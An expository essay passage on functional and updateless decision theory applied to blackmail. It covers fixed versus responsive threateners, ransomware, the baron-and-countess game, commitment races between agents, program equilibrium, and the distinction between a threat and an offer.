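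If the penalty for refusing is death, the refuser can't benefit from a reputation for refusing. One critic of FDT changes mechanical blackmail so that a curse will kill both the blackmailer and the target unless the target pays $1,000. Against a perfect predictor, a follower of FDT refuses, and the blackmailer never casts the curse. The critic argues that if the blackmailer has cast it anyway, the target dies for the sake of situations that never happened.

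This is a serious objection to someone who refuses every threat regardless of the odds. But a follower of FDT who values her life at $10 million would pay $1,000 to save it if the blackmailer's error rate were above one in 10,000. Ordinary blackmailers err more often than that, so she would pay them.

A different example shows that even an agent who weighs the odds can give up her life. A tyrant enjoys watching his bear chase captives. He releases it only if he expects the captive to run, and his predictions are right 99% of the time. Once the bear is released, a captive who runs has a 25% chance of escape, and one who stands still will certainly die. A policy of running gives her about a 26% chance of surviving overall, while a policy of standing still gives her 99%. She therefore plans to stand still, and if the tyrant releases the bear by mistake, she gives up the 25% chance she would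 have had by running.

Almost anyone would want to be able to stick to this plan before the tyrant makes his prediction, but most people would run once he has released the bear. Whether or not standing still is rational at that point, the plan depends on the captive having accurate beliefs about the tyrant. If he intends to release the bear whatever he predicts, but has convinced her that he spares people who would stand still, he can trick her into giving up her only chance of escape.

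## Fixed demands: when the better predictor gives in

A captive who plans to stand still is safe only if the tyrant takes her plan into account. Refusing blackmail has likewise worked because the blackmailer predicted how the target would respond and left refusers alone. If the other side's move doesn't depend on an agent's policy, predicting that move perfectly only lets the agent adjust to it.

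### The human who writes nine

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that Slepnev posted in 2011. A human and an agent that follows proof-based UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it is a very powerful predictor, so she writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does.

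Writing 1 is the best reply to a 9, since 0 earns nothing and any number above 1 takes the total over 10. The proof-searching algorithm starts with the best outcome, $10, and works down, searching for a number that provably leads to each outcome. Because the human writes 9 whatever the agent writes, the algorithm finds no way to get $2 or more. The first outcome it can prove is $1, so it writes 1.

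The pair 9 and 1 is a Nash equilibrium, but so is every other pair that adds up to 10, including 5 and 5. The human gets the larger share because only the agent can adjust its number to the other player's. It knows her number before choosing, while she can't simulate it. In Schelling's examples, a bargainer has to make her commitment visible to the other side, but here the agent sees the human's commitment without any effort on her part. Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a first-mover advantage and find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

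The human chose 9 because she expected the agent to give in, and she might have asked for less if she had expected it to hold out. That counts against one LessWrong reader's view that there is nothing to explain. The reader argued that the problem just stipulates an opponent as rigid as a rock with "9" written on it, and that nobody can get more than $1 from such a rock. Another reader observed that the human is a good predictor too, since she is right about what UDT will do. To predict this, she only needs to know that the agent makes the best reply to whatever it foresees.

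An agent could exploit this by choosing a whole map from the human's numbers to its own. It could write 5 whenever she asks for more than 5, and a human who knew this would ask for 5. UDT1.1 chooses such maps for its observations, but not for facts it works out by calculation, as the case of the digit of π showed. The human's number is such a fact, and the agent has already worked it out by the time it compares maps. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose its policy without updating on logical facts either, and how to do that without causing new problems is an open question.

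Making the best reply to fixed demands also undermines fair agreements. Suppose two people each send a program to play the game, and the programs can read each other's code. If both send the same deterministic program, both copies write the same number, so each person gets at most $5. If that program also makes the best reply to any fixed number, either person could get $9 by instead sending a one-line program that always writes 9. A program that rejected the 9 would remove this incentive, but its sender would get nothing instead of $1 if the other person sent the one-line program anyway.

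Whether to turn down large demands therefore depends on how many opponents are beyond influence. Suppose a share r of humans write some number h above 5 whatever the agent's policy is. The rest write h if the agent accepts it, and 5 if the agent insists on an even split. Accepting earns the agent 10 − h from everybody, while insisting earns it 5 from those who adjust and nothing from the others. Accepting is better if

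10 − h > 5(1 − r), or equivalently r > (h − 5)/5

If the fixed demand is 9, the agent should accept it once more than 80% of humans are fixed. If the demand is 6, the threshold drops to 20%, so the agent should give in more readily to a slightly greedy opponent than to a very greedy one.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

Gary Drescher posed a similar difficulty with a version of Newcomb's problem that LessWrong users call "agent simulates predictor". The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail and relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and can fully simulate the predictor.

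The predictor reasons that the agent will work out her prediction and then treat it as settled. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so she expects the agent to take both, and she leaves box B empty. The agent simulates her, finds that the box is empty, and takes both for $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't finish the simulation might have taken only box B and received $1,000,000.

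*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models this with proof searches. The agent again starts at the best outcome, here $1,001,000, and works down, taking both boxes if it finds no proof. In the successful case, it searches proofs up to a certain length in standard set theory, which is stronger than Peano arithmetic. The predictor fills box B if there is a Peano arithmetic proof, of any length, that the agent takes one box.

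The agent's search is finite, so if it takes one box, this can be proved in arithmetic. Set theory proves that the agent takes one box exactly when arithmetic proves that it does. The agent can't prove that any action yields $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

The agent fails when the two sides swap methods, so that the predictor runs the limited search and the agent can check all of it. Suppose the predictor had proved that the agent takes one box, and had filled box B. The agent would confirm this, prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and take both. The predictor would then have proved something false, which is impossible if her system proves only truths. In that case she finds no such proof, so box B stays empty and the agent gets $1,000.

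The obvious remedy is for the agent not to simulate the predictor. A person can see this, but the versions of UDT that search for proofs have no way to decide to stop thinking. The agent loses only because it uses what it learns from the simulation. If it settled how to respond to each possible prediction before working out the actual one, it could know the prediction and still take one box. It needs the same extension of policy selection in the number game.

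LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists later posts on the problem, including one on whether it is "fair". Its fairness seems to depend on what the predictor notices. If she would recognise a powerful agent that ignores its knowledge of her prediction, she is responding to behaviour, and the problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. But if she assumes that every powerful agent takes both boxes, she is penalising agents for their computing power.

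A crude blackmailer could exploit a sophisticated target in the same way. He doesn't need to model her in detail if he knows that she will predict what he is going to do and then choose her best response. Once she has deduced that the letter is coming, she pays because the demand is smaller than the damage.

### How many fixed threateners it takes

A responsive threatener threatens only targets he expects to pay, while a fixed threatener makes the threat regardless of the target's policy. A simple model gives the share of fixed threateners at which a target should start paying.

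Suppose she faces one possible threatener, who is fixed with probability r and otherwise responsive. Either kind would demand d and threaten damage D. The responsive kind predicts her perfectly, the fixed kind always carries out the threat if she refuses, and payment always prevents the damage. She can't tell the two kinds apart, and her policy doesn't change r.

If her policy is to pay, both kinds threaten her and she loses d. If her policy is to refuse, only a fixed threatener bothers her, and she loses rD on average. Paying is the better policy if

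d < rD, or equivalently r > d/D

In mechanical blackmail, with a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, she should pay once fixed threateners make up more than 0.1% of the total. In counterfactual blackmail, with a demand of $100 million and damage of $150 million, she should pay only if they make up more than two thirds.

The limit has the same form as the one for a predictor's errors, and the two risks add up. If responsive threateners also threaten refusers by mistake with probability e, a refuser suffers the damage with probability r + (1 − r)e. In mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.05%, refusing is better only if fewer than about 0.05% of threateners are fixed.

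When the demand is small and the threatened damage is large, paying is therefore the better policy, even if refusing would deter almost every blackmailer. Suppose the target in mechanical blackmail will face a thousand possible blackmailers, two of whom are fixed. A policy of refusing deters the other 998 but costs her $2,000,000, while paying costs her $1,000,000.

Fixed threateners also make her vulnerable to responsive ones. If 1% of threateners are fixed, the damage is $1,000,000, and the fixed threateners demand less than $10,000, she does better to pay. Responsive threateners, who would otherwise get nothing from her, can then demand the same amount and collect it.

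She can't easily learn r from experience. If she refuses, every threat she receives in this model comes from a fixed threatener, and she never sees the people she has deterred. If she pays, she hears from both kinds and doesn't know which of them would have left a refuser alone.

### Paying only the fixed ones

A policy can depend on anything the target observes, so she might try to pay fixed threateners and refuse everyone else. Suppose fixed threateners have a visible mark that others can't copy. She then pays d with probability r, for an average cost of rd. In mechanical blackmail with r at 0.05%, this policy costs 50 cents on average, compared with $500 for always refusing and $1,000 for always paying.

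But a responsive threatener who predicts this policy gains by copying the mark and sending his demand, provided that copying costs him less than d. Once all the responsive threateners have done this, she pays everybody and loses as much as if she had never looked for the mark.

Before giving in, the target needs to know whether the threatener would have threatened someone who was going to refuse. Proof that he can't back down doesn't establish this. The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail can't stop his program once it is running, but he starts it only if he expects the target to pay. He is therefore responsive, even though by the time she reads the letter he is as unable to back down as a fixed threatener. She can't tell from the letter which kind of threatener sent it.

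An imperfect test can still help. Suppose 10% of responsive threateners can pass as fixed, and only these send her a demand. With r at 0.05%, paying anyone who looks fixed costs her about $100 on average, while always refusing costs $500. Once about half of responsive threateners can pass, the test no longer helps and she does better to refuse everyone. Paying those who pass also gives the others a reason to get better at imitating fixed threateners.

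A record of threatening known refusers, and then carrying out the threats, would be harder to fake. Each such episode in mechanical blackmail costs the blackmailer $1,000,000, so he would need more than a thousand later payments of $1,000 to recover the cost of one. If he expects that many payments, he may find it worthwhile to become a fixed threatener in earnest. (The baron and the countess face this possibility in the next section.)

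### Ransomware

Mass extortion comes close to the fixed case in real life. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until she pays for a key. An attacker can send it to thousands of computers without knowing how their owners make decisions. Carrying out the threat takes him almost no effort, because the files stay locked unless he unlocks them. He therefore has little reason to find out who would refuse.

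Suppose a company would lose $50,000 if it lost its files, the ransom is $5,000, and the key works 70% of the time. A company that pays loses the ransom and still has a 30% chance of losing the files, so an attack costs it $20,000 on average. A company that refuses loses $50,000. If attackers hit companies that pay and companies that refuse equally often, a follower of FDT pays, as followers of CDT and EDT do.

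Refusing would be the better policy if refusers suffered fewer than 40% as many attacks as payers. An attacker who chooses his victims might produce such a difference, for example by preferring companies with ransom insurance because they are more likely to pay. A company known to have no such insurance might then escape some attacks. But if an attacker selects only for wealth, refusing does not protect a rich company from being attacked.

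Refusers can hardly make a mass attack unprofitable either. If a ransomware attack costs $10 per victim and the ransom is $5,000, the attacker makes a profit as long as more than 0.2% of victims pay. Followers of FDT who reason alike would take one another's refusals into account, but to make the attack unprofitable they would still have to make up nearly all the victims who would otherwise pay. In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, a blackmailer who threatened everyone would lose money once more than about 0.1% of his targets refused, because each refusal costs him $1,000,000.

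### Evolution with readable agents

Computer simulations offer another way to compare the theories. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates a population in which agents who earn more are copied more often and those who earn less are more likely to die. In each generation, every agent plays 100 rounds. The program then copies 1% of the population, removes 1%, and changes the type of another 0.1% at random.

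The simulations test what Topper calls "costless commitment", meaning that an agent whose behaviour others can predict gets the benefits of a binding promise without making one. Suppose that, in Parfit's hitchhiker, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the driver's prediction of whether the traveller will pay is right only 70% of the time. A policy of paying $1,000 in the city then loses $300,700 on average, and a policy of refusing loses $700,000.

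The simulation closest to this case uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. It starts with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. The smaller prize is 1,000, the larger is 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent earns 9,910 per round on average and a CDT agent earns 1,100. FDT quickly takes over, within 200 generations even if every agent starts with CDT. With these prizes, FDT's willingness to leave the smaller prize is an advantage whenever the predictor is right more than about 53% of the time.

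Topper also ran six simulations with random prizes and a random predictor accuracy above 50%. FDT quickly took over in three of them, and in all three the predictor was right at least 68.9% of the time. If the prizes are too close together or the predictor is too inaccurate, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so neither theory has an advantage.

In another simulation, 10,000 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate and agents who always defect, as CDT recommends. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents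 earn 6.8 on average, defectors earn 6.1 and unconditional cooperators earn 3.1. FDT agents go on to dominate the population.

When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than the defectors. They begin to win when it is right around 65% of the time. They can also take over a population that starts at about 90% CDT, but only if random mutation is switched on.

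These results depend on agents being unable to fake the signal. Among FDT agents, a defector whose signal usually reveals him as a defector earns about 4.3 per round, while an FDT agent earns 6.7. A defector who gave off the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent would earn 9.4. Such defectors would multiply until the signal was no longer worth trusting, much as responsive threateners can make a target's test for fixed threateners unreliable.

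Topper hopes that simulations can settle questions about rationality that philosophical argument has not. The simulations show that a disposition to pay or cooperate can spread when others can detect it. But they measure average success over many rounds, the standard FDT's defenders already prefer. Schwarz could accept every result as good advice for an engineer and still deny that someone who sees two full boxes should leave one behind.

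None of Topper's games contains a threat. (The third is a number-guessing contest, in which FDT settles at about 78% of the population.) The predictor in the transparent-box game has nothing to gain or lose and never reproduces. It stays responsive however the agents behave, so the simulation can't show whether their policies would encourage fixed threateners.

If threateners evolved too, a simple calculation suggests that the success of fixed threateners would depend on how targets respond and how much it costs to carry out a threat. Suppose a share q of targets pay d to everyone who threatens them, the rest refuse, and carrying out a threat costs the threatener c. For each target he considers, a responsive threatener earns qd on average, while a fixed one earns qd − (1 − q)c. In mechanical blackmail with 99% of targets paying, a responsive blackmailer earns $990 and a fixed one loses $9,010,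 so fixed blackmailers should die out. If targets instead learn to recognise fixed threateners and pay only them, the fixed ones earn d from every target, the responsive ones earn nothing, and fixed threateners should spread. Fixed threateners should also do well when c is close to zero, as with ransomware, because they spend nothing on prediction.

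## The baron and the countess: when both sides choose policies

Fixed threateners can do well if targets learn to pay them, so a threatener who can choose his policy has a reason to become one. He might commit to threatening people however they respond, just as a target might commit to refusing anyone who threatens her. Each would like the other to accept the commitment as fixed and adapt to it.

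### The baron's four tactics

Stuart Armstrong set out this problem in *The Blackmail Equation*, using a model he credits to Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair. The countess can pay the baron or not, and the baron can reveal the affair or stay silent. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100 units of utility. A payment moves 10 units from her to him. In each cell below, the baron's payoff comes first.

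| | She pays | She doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The baron acts second, so he can choose a tactic that makes his response depend on what the countess does. For each tactic, he asks what she would do if she knew he had adopted it.

| The baron's tactic | Her best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal if she pays, stay silent if she doesn't | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
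| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Stay silent if she pays, reveal if she doesn't | Pay | 10, −10 |

The last tactic, blackmail, is the best for the baron. Since the countess pays, he never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong remarks that the baron could threaten to burn down his own palace too.

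The baron wins because Armstrong designed the countess's program to work out the baron's tactic and treat it as fixed, and designed the baron to know this. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Omega has the same advantage in Newcomb's problem, because he makes the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice, while the agent can only take one box or two.

Suppose instead that the countess chooses a response to each of the baron's four tactics, and that he must treat her choice as fixed. If she never pays, he loses 100 by blackmailing her and nothing by staying silent, so he stays silent. Armstrong argues that they can't both have the superior vantage, because each would have to be right that the other treats their decision as fixed. The countess's brother, the archduke, could protect her by threatening to shoot the baron if he blackmails her, but only if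 the archduke has the superior vantage over the baron.

Armstrong's readers asked why the countess couldn't have committed beforehand never to pay. One answered that whoever commits first wins. Another objected that there is no "first" for agents that are programs, because an agent's code already determines what it would do in every situation. On this view, the question is which facts about the other player affect each program's action.

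### A game between policies

The same conflict arises with the figures from counterfactual blackmail, where the threatener demands $100 million and carrying out the threat would cost each side $150 million. The target's policy is to pay or to refuse. The threatener threatens either everyone or only those whose policy is to pay, and he always carries out the threat if the target refuses. The payoffs are in millions of dollars, with the threatener's first.

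| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten everyone | 100, −100 | −150, −150 |
| Threaten only payers | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the baron threatens everyone and the countess pays. She would lose another $50 million by refusing, and he would gain nothing by threatening only payers. In the other, he threatens only payers and she refuses. She would lose $100 million by switching to paying, and he would lose $150 million by threatening her anyway.

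The other two combinations are unstable. If he threatens only payers and she pays, she would do better to refuse. If he threatens everyone and she refuses, he would do better to leave her alone.

For the baron, threatening everyone is weakly dominated by threatening only payers, which means it never does better and sometimes does worse. Both policies earn $100 million against a payer, but against a refuser, threatening everyone loses $150 million while threatening only payers loses nothing. Threatening only payers is therefore the better policy if there is even a small chance that the countess will refuse. Game theorists often discard equilibria that rely on weakly dominated strategies, which here would leave only the equilibrium in which the countess refuses.

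But the dominance argument assumes that the target's policy stays the same whichever policy the threatener chooses. If she can read his policy, she can pay when he threatens everyone and refuse when he threatens only payers. He then gets $100 million from the first policy and nothing from the second. Taking both boxes is dominant in Newcomb's problem, but followers of FDT reject it because the predictor's move depends on theirs. They therefore can't consistently insist that a threatener follow dominance when his target is predicting him.

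Each side can therefore get the equilibrium it prefers by committing first, provided the other side sees the commitment. If the threatener binds himself to threaten everyone, the target's best response is to pay, and if she binds herself to refuse, his best response is to leave her alone. But if both commit before seeing what the other has done, both lose $150 million.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers what happens when agents on both sides notice this advantage. He is concerned with agents who judge their options only by expected consequences and don't care how those options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

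Two such agents will each want to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins if the other notices in time to swerve.

For Kokotajlo, who commits "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, which needn't match the order in time. An agent can learn about these commitments just by thinking, since even basic game theory is enough to predict what an opponent is likely to demand. An agent that expects to back down if it discovers that its opponent is tough therefore has a reason to commit before thinking for long. Demski describes an encounter between two updateless agents as a race to make the least informed decision.

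Both sides can think it worthwhile to commit without knowing whether the other already has. Suppose that whoever holds back will give way. Let s be the threatener's probability that the target has already bound herself to refuse, and r her probability that he has already bound himself to threaten everyone. The earlier limits for counterfactual blackmail apply here too. Binding himself is profitable if she is more than 60% likely to pay, so s must be below 40%. Binding herself to refuse leaves her better off on average than paying if r is below two thirds.

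If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has committed, both commit. He expects to gain $25 million, and she expects to lose $45 million instead of $100 million. Because both have committed, each loses $150 million. Their arithmetic was correct, and their estimates may have been reasonable given what they knew. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) stresses this distinction between what is best given an agent's uncertainty and what turns out best. Rational agents won't necessarily avoid a fight just because it is bad for everyone involved.

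Agents can also fight when both intend only to defend themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two AIs meet many years later, they go to war.

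The two standards can clash in a simple division. Suppose two parties can share $100 million, but one of them has no use for more than $50 million. The Nash solution gives each $50 million. The other solution gives $66.7 million to the party who could use it all and $33.3 million to the other, so that each gets two thirds of their maximum. If each party insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $116.7 million, and they will fight if both have bound themselves to do so rather than accept less.

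Kokotajlo expects some readers to object that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early works against the learning that would improve them. Ruinous threats may be fairly rare among people, but people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a program can change its own code. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

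One of his readers suggests refusing to look. If a driver in a game of Chicken wears a blindfold, the other driver can't influence him by throwing out the steering wheel and so has no reason to do it. Schelling's advice to make oneself unreachable works the same way. But the blindfold helps only if the other driver knows about it before he throws out the wheel. Putting it on is therefore another early commitment, and a driver who wrongly thinks his opponent can see may still cause a crash.

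Derek Parfit described a similar contest in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share an island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave can free himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer". Parfit notes that this works only because the master foolishly didn't threaten to blow up the island if the slave changed his disposition. If he had, the slave would have needed to be ready to ignore that threat too.

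At the end of Parfit's story, the master forgets that the slave has changed and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire his disposition but irrational to act on it. Schwarz takes a similar view of a refusal that comes too late to deter anyone.

### Whether refusal removes the reason to threaten

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. If a target's response makes threats unprofitable, a threatener gains nothing by committing early. He developed TDT because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and he recommends similar doubt that they would have to race. He finds it especially suspicious when the weaker reasoner comes out ahead, as the human who writes nine does.

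DiGiovanni and Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless agents, reply that this argument also works for the threatener. The target reasons that if she refuses whatever he does, he will see that threatening her is pointless. This assumes that he will choose his policy in response to hers, even though she avoids choosing hers in response to his because otherwise he could control her. The threatener can likewise reason that if he threatens her whatever she does, she will see that refusing is pointless.

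DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents are back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once. The more each agent expects the other to yield, the more reason it has to be aggressive, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

Soto makes the same point about fair division. A player who insists on half of $10 expects greedy opponents to demand less in response. But an opponent can also punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his own, expecting them to change theirs.

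This would matter less if capable agents all reasoned alike. DiGiovanni doubts that they do, since two agents who accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or attend to different evidence. An agent who expects the other to yield also has a reason not to reason as the other does. Even running the same program wouldn't settle which agent yields in the game above. If each agent had an even chance of playing either role, both equilibria would be worth zero to it on average, because the payment only moves money from one role to the other. Each agent would have a reason to avoid the clash but none to prefer one equilibrium over the other.

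In February 2024, Soto described the choice as a trade-off. An agent who lets her actions depend on what she learns about an opponent can avoid a clash, but the opponent can exploit this. Yudkowsky answered that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because she can learn anything and still respond as her earlier self would have wanted. He added that information could harm her only if some "perverse" agent punished her for having it, and that agent would lose by doing so.

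Yudkowsky is right that learning about a threatener's commitment need not give him power over the target. If she has chosen to refuse and then discovers that he has bound himself to threaten everyone, she can still refuse. Soto agrees, and says he was exaggerating when he described such agents as afraid of information. He asks whether her policy should *respond* to what she learns.

The answer depends on how likely she originally thought it was that he had bound himself. If she put the chance below two thirds, her earlier self would have wanted her to refuse, and she loses $150 million instead of $100 million. His earlier self made a similar estimate about her. Being updateless makes each of them act consistently with their own estimate, but the two estimates can still be incompatible.

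Someone who threatens everyone still profits on average if more than 60% of targets respond to his policy by paying, so the remark about perverse agents doesn't settle the matter either. His policy is self-defeating only if enough targets refuse, and the two sides disagree about whether enough would.

In another exchange, Yudkowsky told Soto that intelligent agents wouldn't play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level takes $9 out of $10. If an opponent is stupid enough to try, he said, one turns down the bad offer, and the opponent suffers for it. Soto pointed out that the person who turns down the remaining dollar suffers too.

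Soto and DiGiovanni seem right that choosing policies doesn't by itself determine who yields. But the two positions are not as alike as their argument suggests. In the game above, the threatener risks $150 million to gain $100 million, while the target risks an extra $50 million to save $100 million. More generally, if c is what it costs him to carry out the threat, committing blindly is worthwhile for each side under these conditions:

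Threatener: s < d/(c + d)

Target: r < d/D

A high cost of carrying out threats therefore favours refusers. If c were $1 million instead of $150 million, the baron should commit unless he was more than 99% sure that the countess had already committed. When a threat is cheap to carry out, as in ransomware, the threatener has little reason not to commit.

There are other reasons for hope. DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be normal, because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. Kokotajlo thinks few agents will start out as pure bullies or pure cowards, and many will have inherited or learned some resistance to exploitation. He also observes that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

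Wei Dai is less confident. He notes that people often give in to threats, and that he has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress. He suspects that the best answer may be a messy mixture of racing and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. Yudkowsky had been describing properties that a solution should have, without claiming to know how to derive one.

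Soto adds that greater intelligence may not help. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of yourself. Agents who become better at coordinating may also become better at gaining an advantage over one another.

### Programs that read each other's code

If the trouble is that each side commits without seeing what the other has done, it might help to let them commit to rules that respond to each other. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 to study this. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

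The economist Preston McAfee had already described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma against an exact copy (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), two copies of McAfee's program earn 2 each. A player who submits any other program against it earns at most 1, because McAfee's program defects.

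DiGiovanni points out that even a follower of CDT would submit this program, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate. The players therefore don't need a theory that recognises logical effects. But the program defects if the other program's code differs even trivially from its own. Later programs avoid this by searching for a proof that the other will cooperate, or by simulating the other with a small chance at each step of stopping the simulation and cooperating.

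Reading code removes the obstacle to cooperation, but it also makes many other outcomes stable. Roughly, an outcome can be stable if it gives each player at least as much as they could secure even if the other tried to hurt them. In the blackmail game, let t be any sum from $0 to $100 million.

1. The threatener submits a program that leaves the target alone if her program is the expected one, which pays him t. Otherwise it releases the virus and demands $100 million.
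2. The target submits a program that pays t if his program is the expected one. Otherwise it pays nothing.
3. If she submits a different program, he releases the virus and she loses at least $100 million, so she can't gain by switching.
4. If he submits a different program, she pays nothing and he gets at most zero, so he can't gain either.

If t is zero, nobody pays anything. If t is $100 million, she loses as much as she would by giving in to ordinary blackmail. These outcomes are all equally stable by the standard of program equilibrium.

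Coercion is possible even in the prisoner's dilemma if the programs can observe the same random event. A player can submit a program that defects 49% of the time if the other player always cooperates, and defects every time otherwise. If the other player accepts, they average 1.02 and the exploiter averages 2.49. Accepting is slightly better for the exploited player than mutual defection, which would give them 1.

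The players must also submit their programs without knowing what the other will submit. If the target's program is written for t to be zero and the threatener's for t to be $100 million, neither program recognises the other. She refuses to pay, he releases the virus, and each loses $150 million. The race now takes place when the players choose their programs, even though the programs can read each other perfectly.

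### Responding to some facts and not others

An agent who responds to everything she learns can correct mistakes in her original policy, but anyone who commits before she does can steer her. Keeping to the original policy whatever she learns prevents both. A partially updateless agent is in between, responding to some kinds of information and not others. For instance, the countess might let her answer depend on how much the baron demands, but not on whether he has bound himself.

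One suggestion is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent who does this never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. However, she refuses to pay in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, and an opponent can exploit her if she can deduce the opponent's commitment. The suggestion's proponent accepts these losses because they think such cases are rare. Soto is less sure that they are rare in bargaining, where an agent may learn about opponents mainly by reasoning about them.

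Another suggestion, from 2023, is open-minded updatelessness. The agent follows the policy her earlier self would have chosen had she been aware of possibilities that only occurred to her later. If one of Kokotajlo's two machines had never thought of the other's standard of fairness, it could revise its commitment. DiGiovanni grants that this would prevent conflicts caused by such oversights. But it wouldn't help if both machines had known about both standards from the start and each had gambled that the other would yield.

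Soto argues that an opponent could influence an agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. To prevent this, the agent must use its prior to choose a rule in advance for which facts to act on, and agents with different priors may choose rules that clash. Soto doesn't know which agents would do better in the long run. Those that rely entirely on their priors may destroy themselves in conflicts, while those that always adapt may lose their resources to exploiters.

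One of Armstrong's readers proposed that the countess pay a blackmailer who would have threatened her even if she had been certain to refuse, unless somebody had deliberately made him that way. This rule removes the reward for becoming someone who threatens regardless, and it spares her from fights with people who never had a choice. But she would have to know how the baron came to be that way, and a baron who has already bound himself may still ruin her, even though her rule denies him the reward he hoped for.

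Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could keep studying bargaining in general, but put off thinking in detail about what particular opponents might commit to until it has found policies that work well. This may prevent some hasty commitments, though it relies on opponents not making their own commitments in the meantime.

Recent proposals have not settled the matter. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) initially claimed that an agent could resist an opponent's influence by not simulating the opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The weaker claim that remained was that the method could prevent disaster when both sides commit to demands that overlap slightly. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflicts involving AI, published a research agenda on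 limiting the damage when bargaining fails.

Kokotajlo has also considered giving an agent a near-absolute rule against letting others exploit it. Before each action, the agent would check whether it was giving in to exploitation, and refuse if it was. A critic replied that exploiters could adopt equally rigid rules against compromise. The agent would also have to distinguish exploitation from a reasonable request, and Kokotajlo's two machines went to war over that distinction.

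## Telling a threat from an offer: taxes, gifts and car bombs

An agent whose policy is to refuse threats but accept trades needs a way to tell them apart. Vladimir Nesov raises this problem in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. If you use the wrong standard, someone who leaves your car alone is making you "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car", and can ask for something in return. The opposite mistake is to treat a shopkeeper as an attacker because he won't give you his goods for free.

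Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to its owner, and a man with a bomb demands $1,000 to spare it. She ends up with $9,000 in value if she pays and nothing if she refuses. The figures are the same if she has no car and a dealer offers to sell her this one for $1,000. The cases differ in what she would have had without the proposal, which is a car in the first and no car in the second. Philosophers call this outcome the baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it doesn't. The same words can make either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

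### Four tests and three cases

Most later work on the baseline starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him one beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen.

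Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts a case in which the rule can also favour the usual course of events. A dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also perform an unpleasant task. Morally the dealer should supply no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is a threat.

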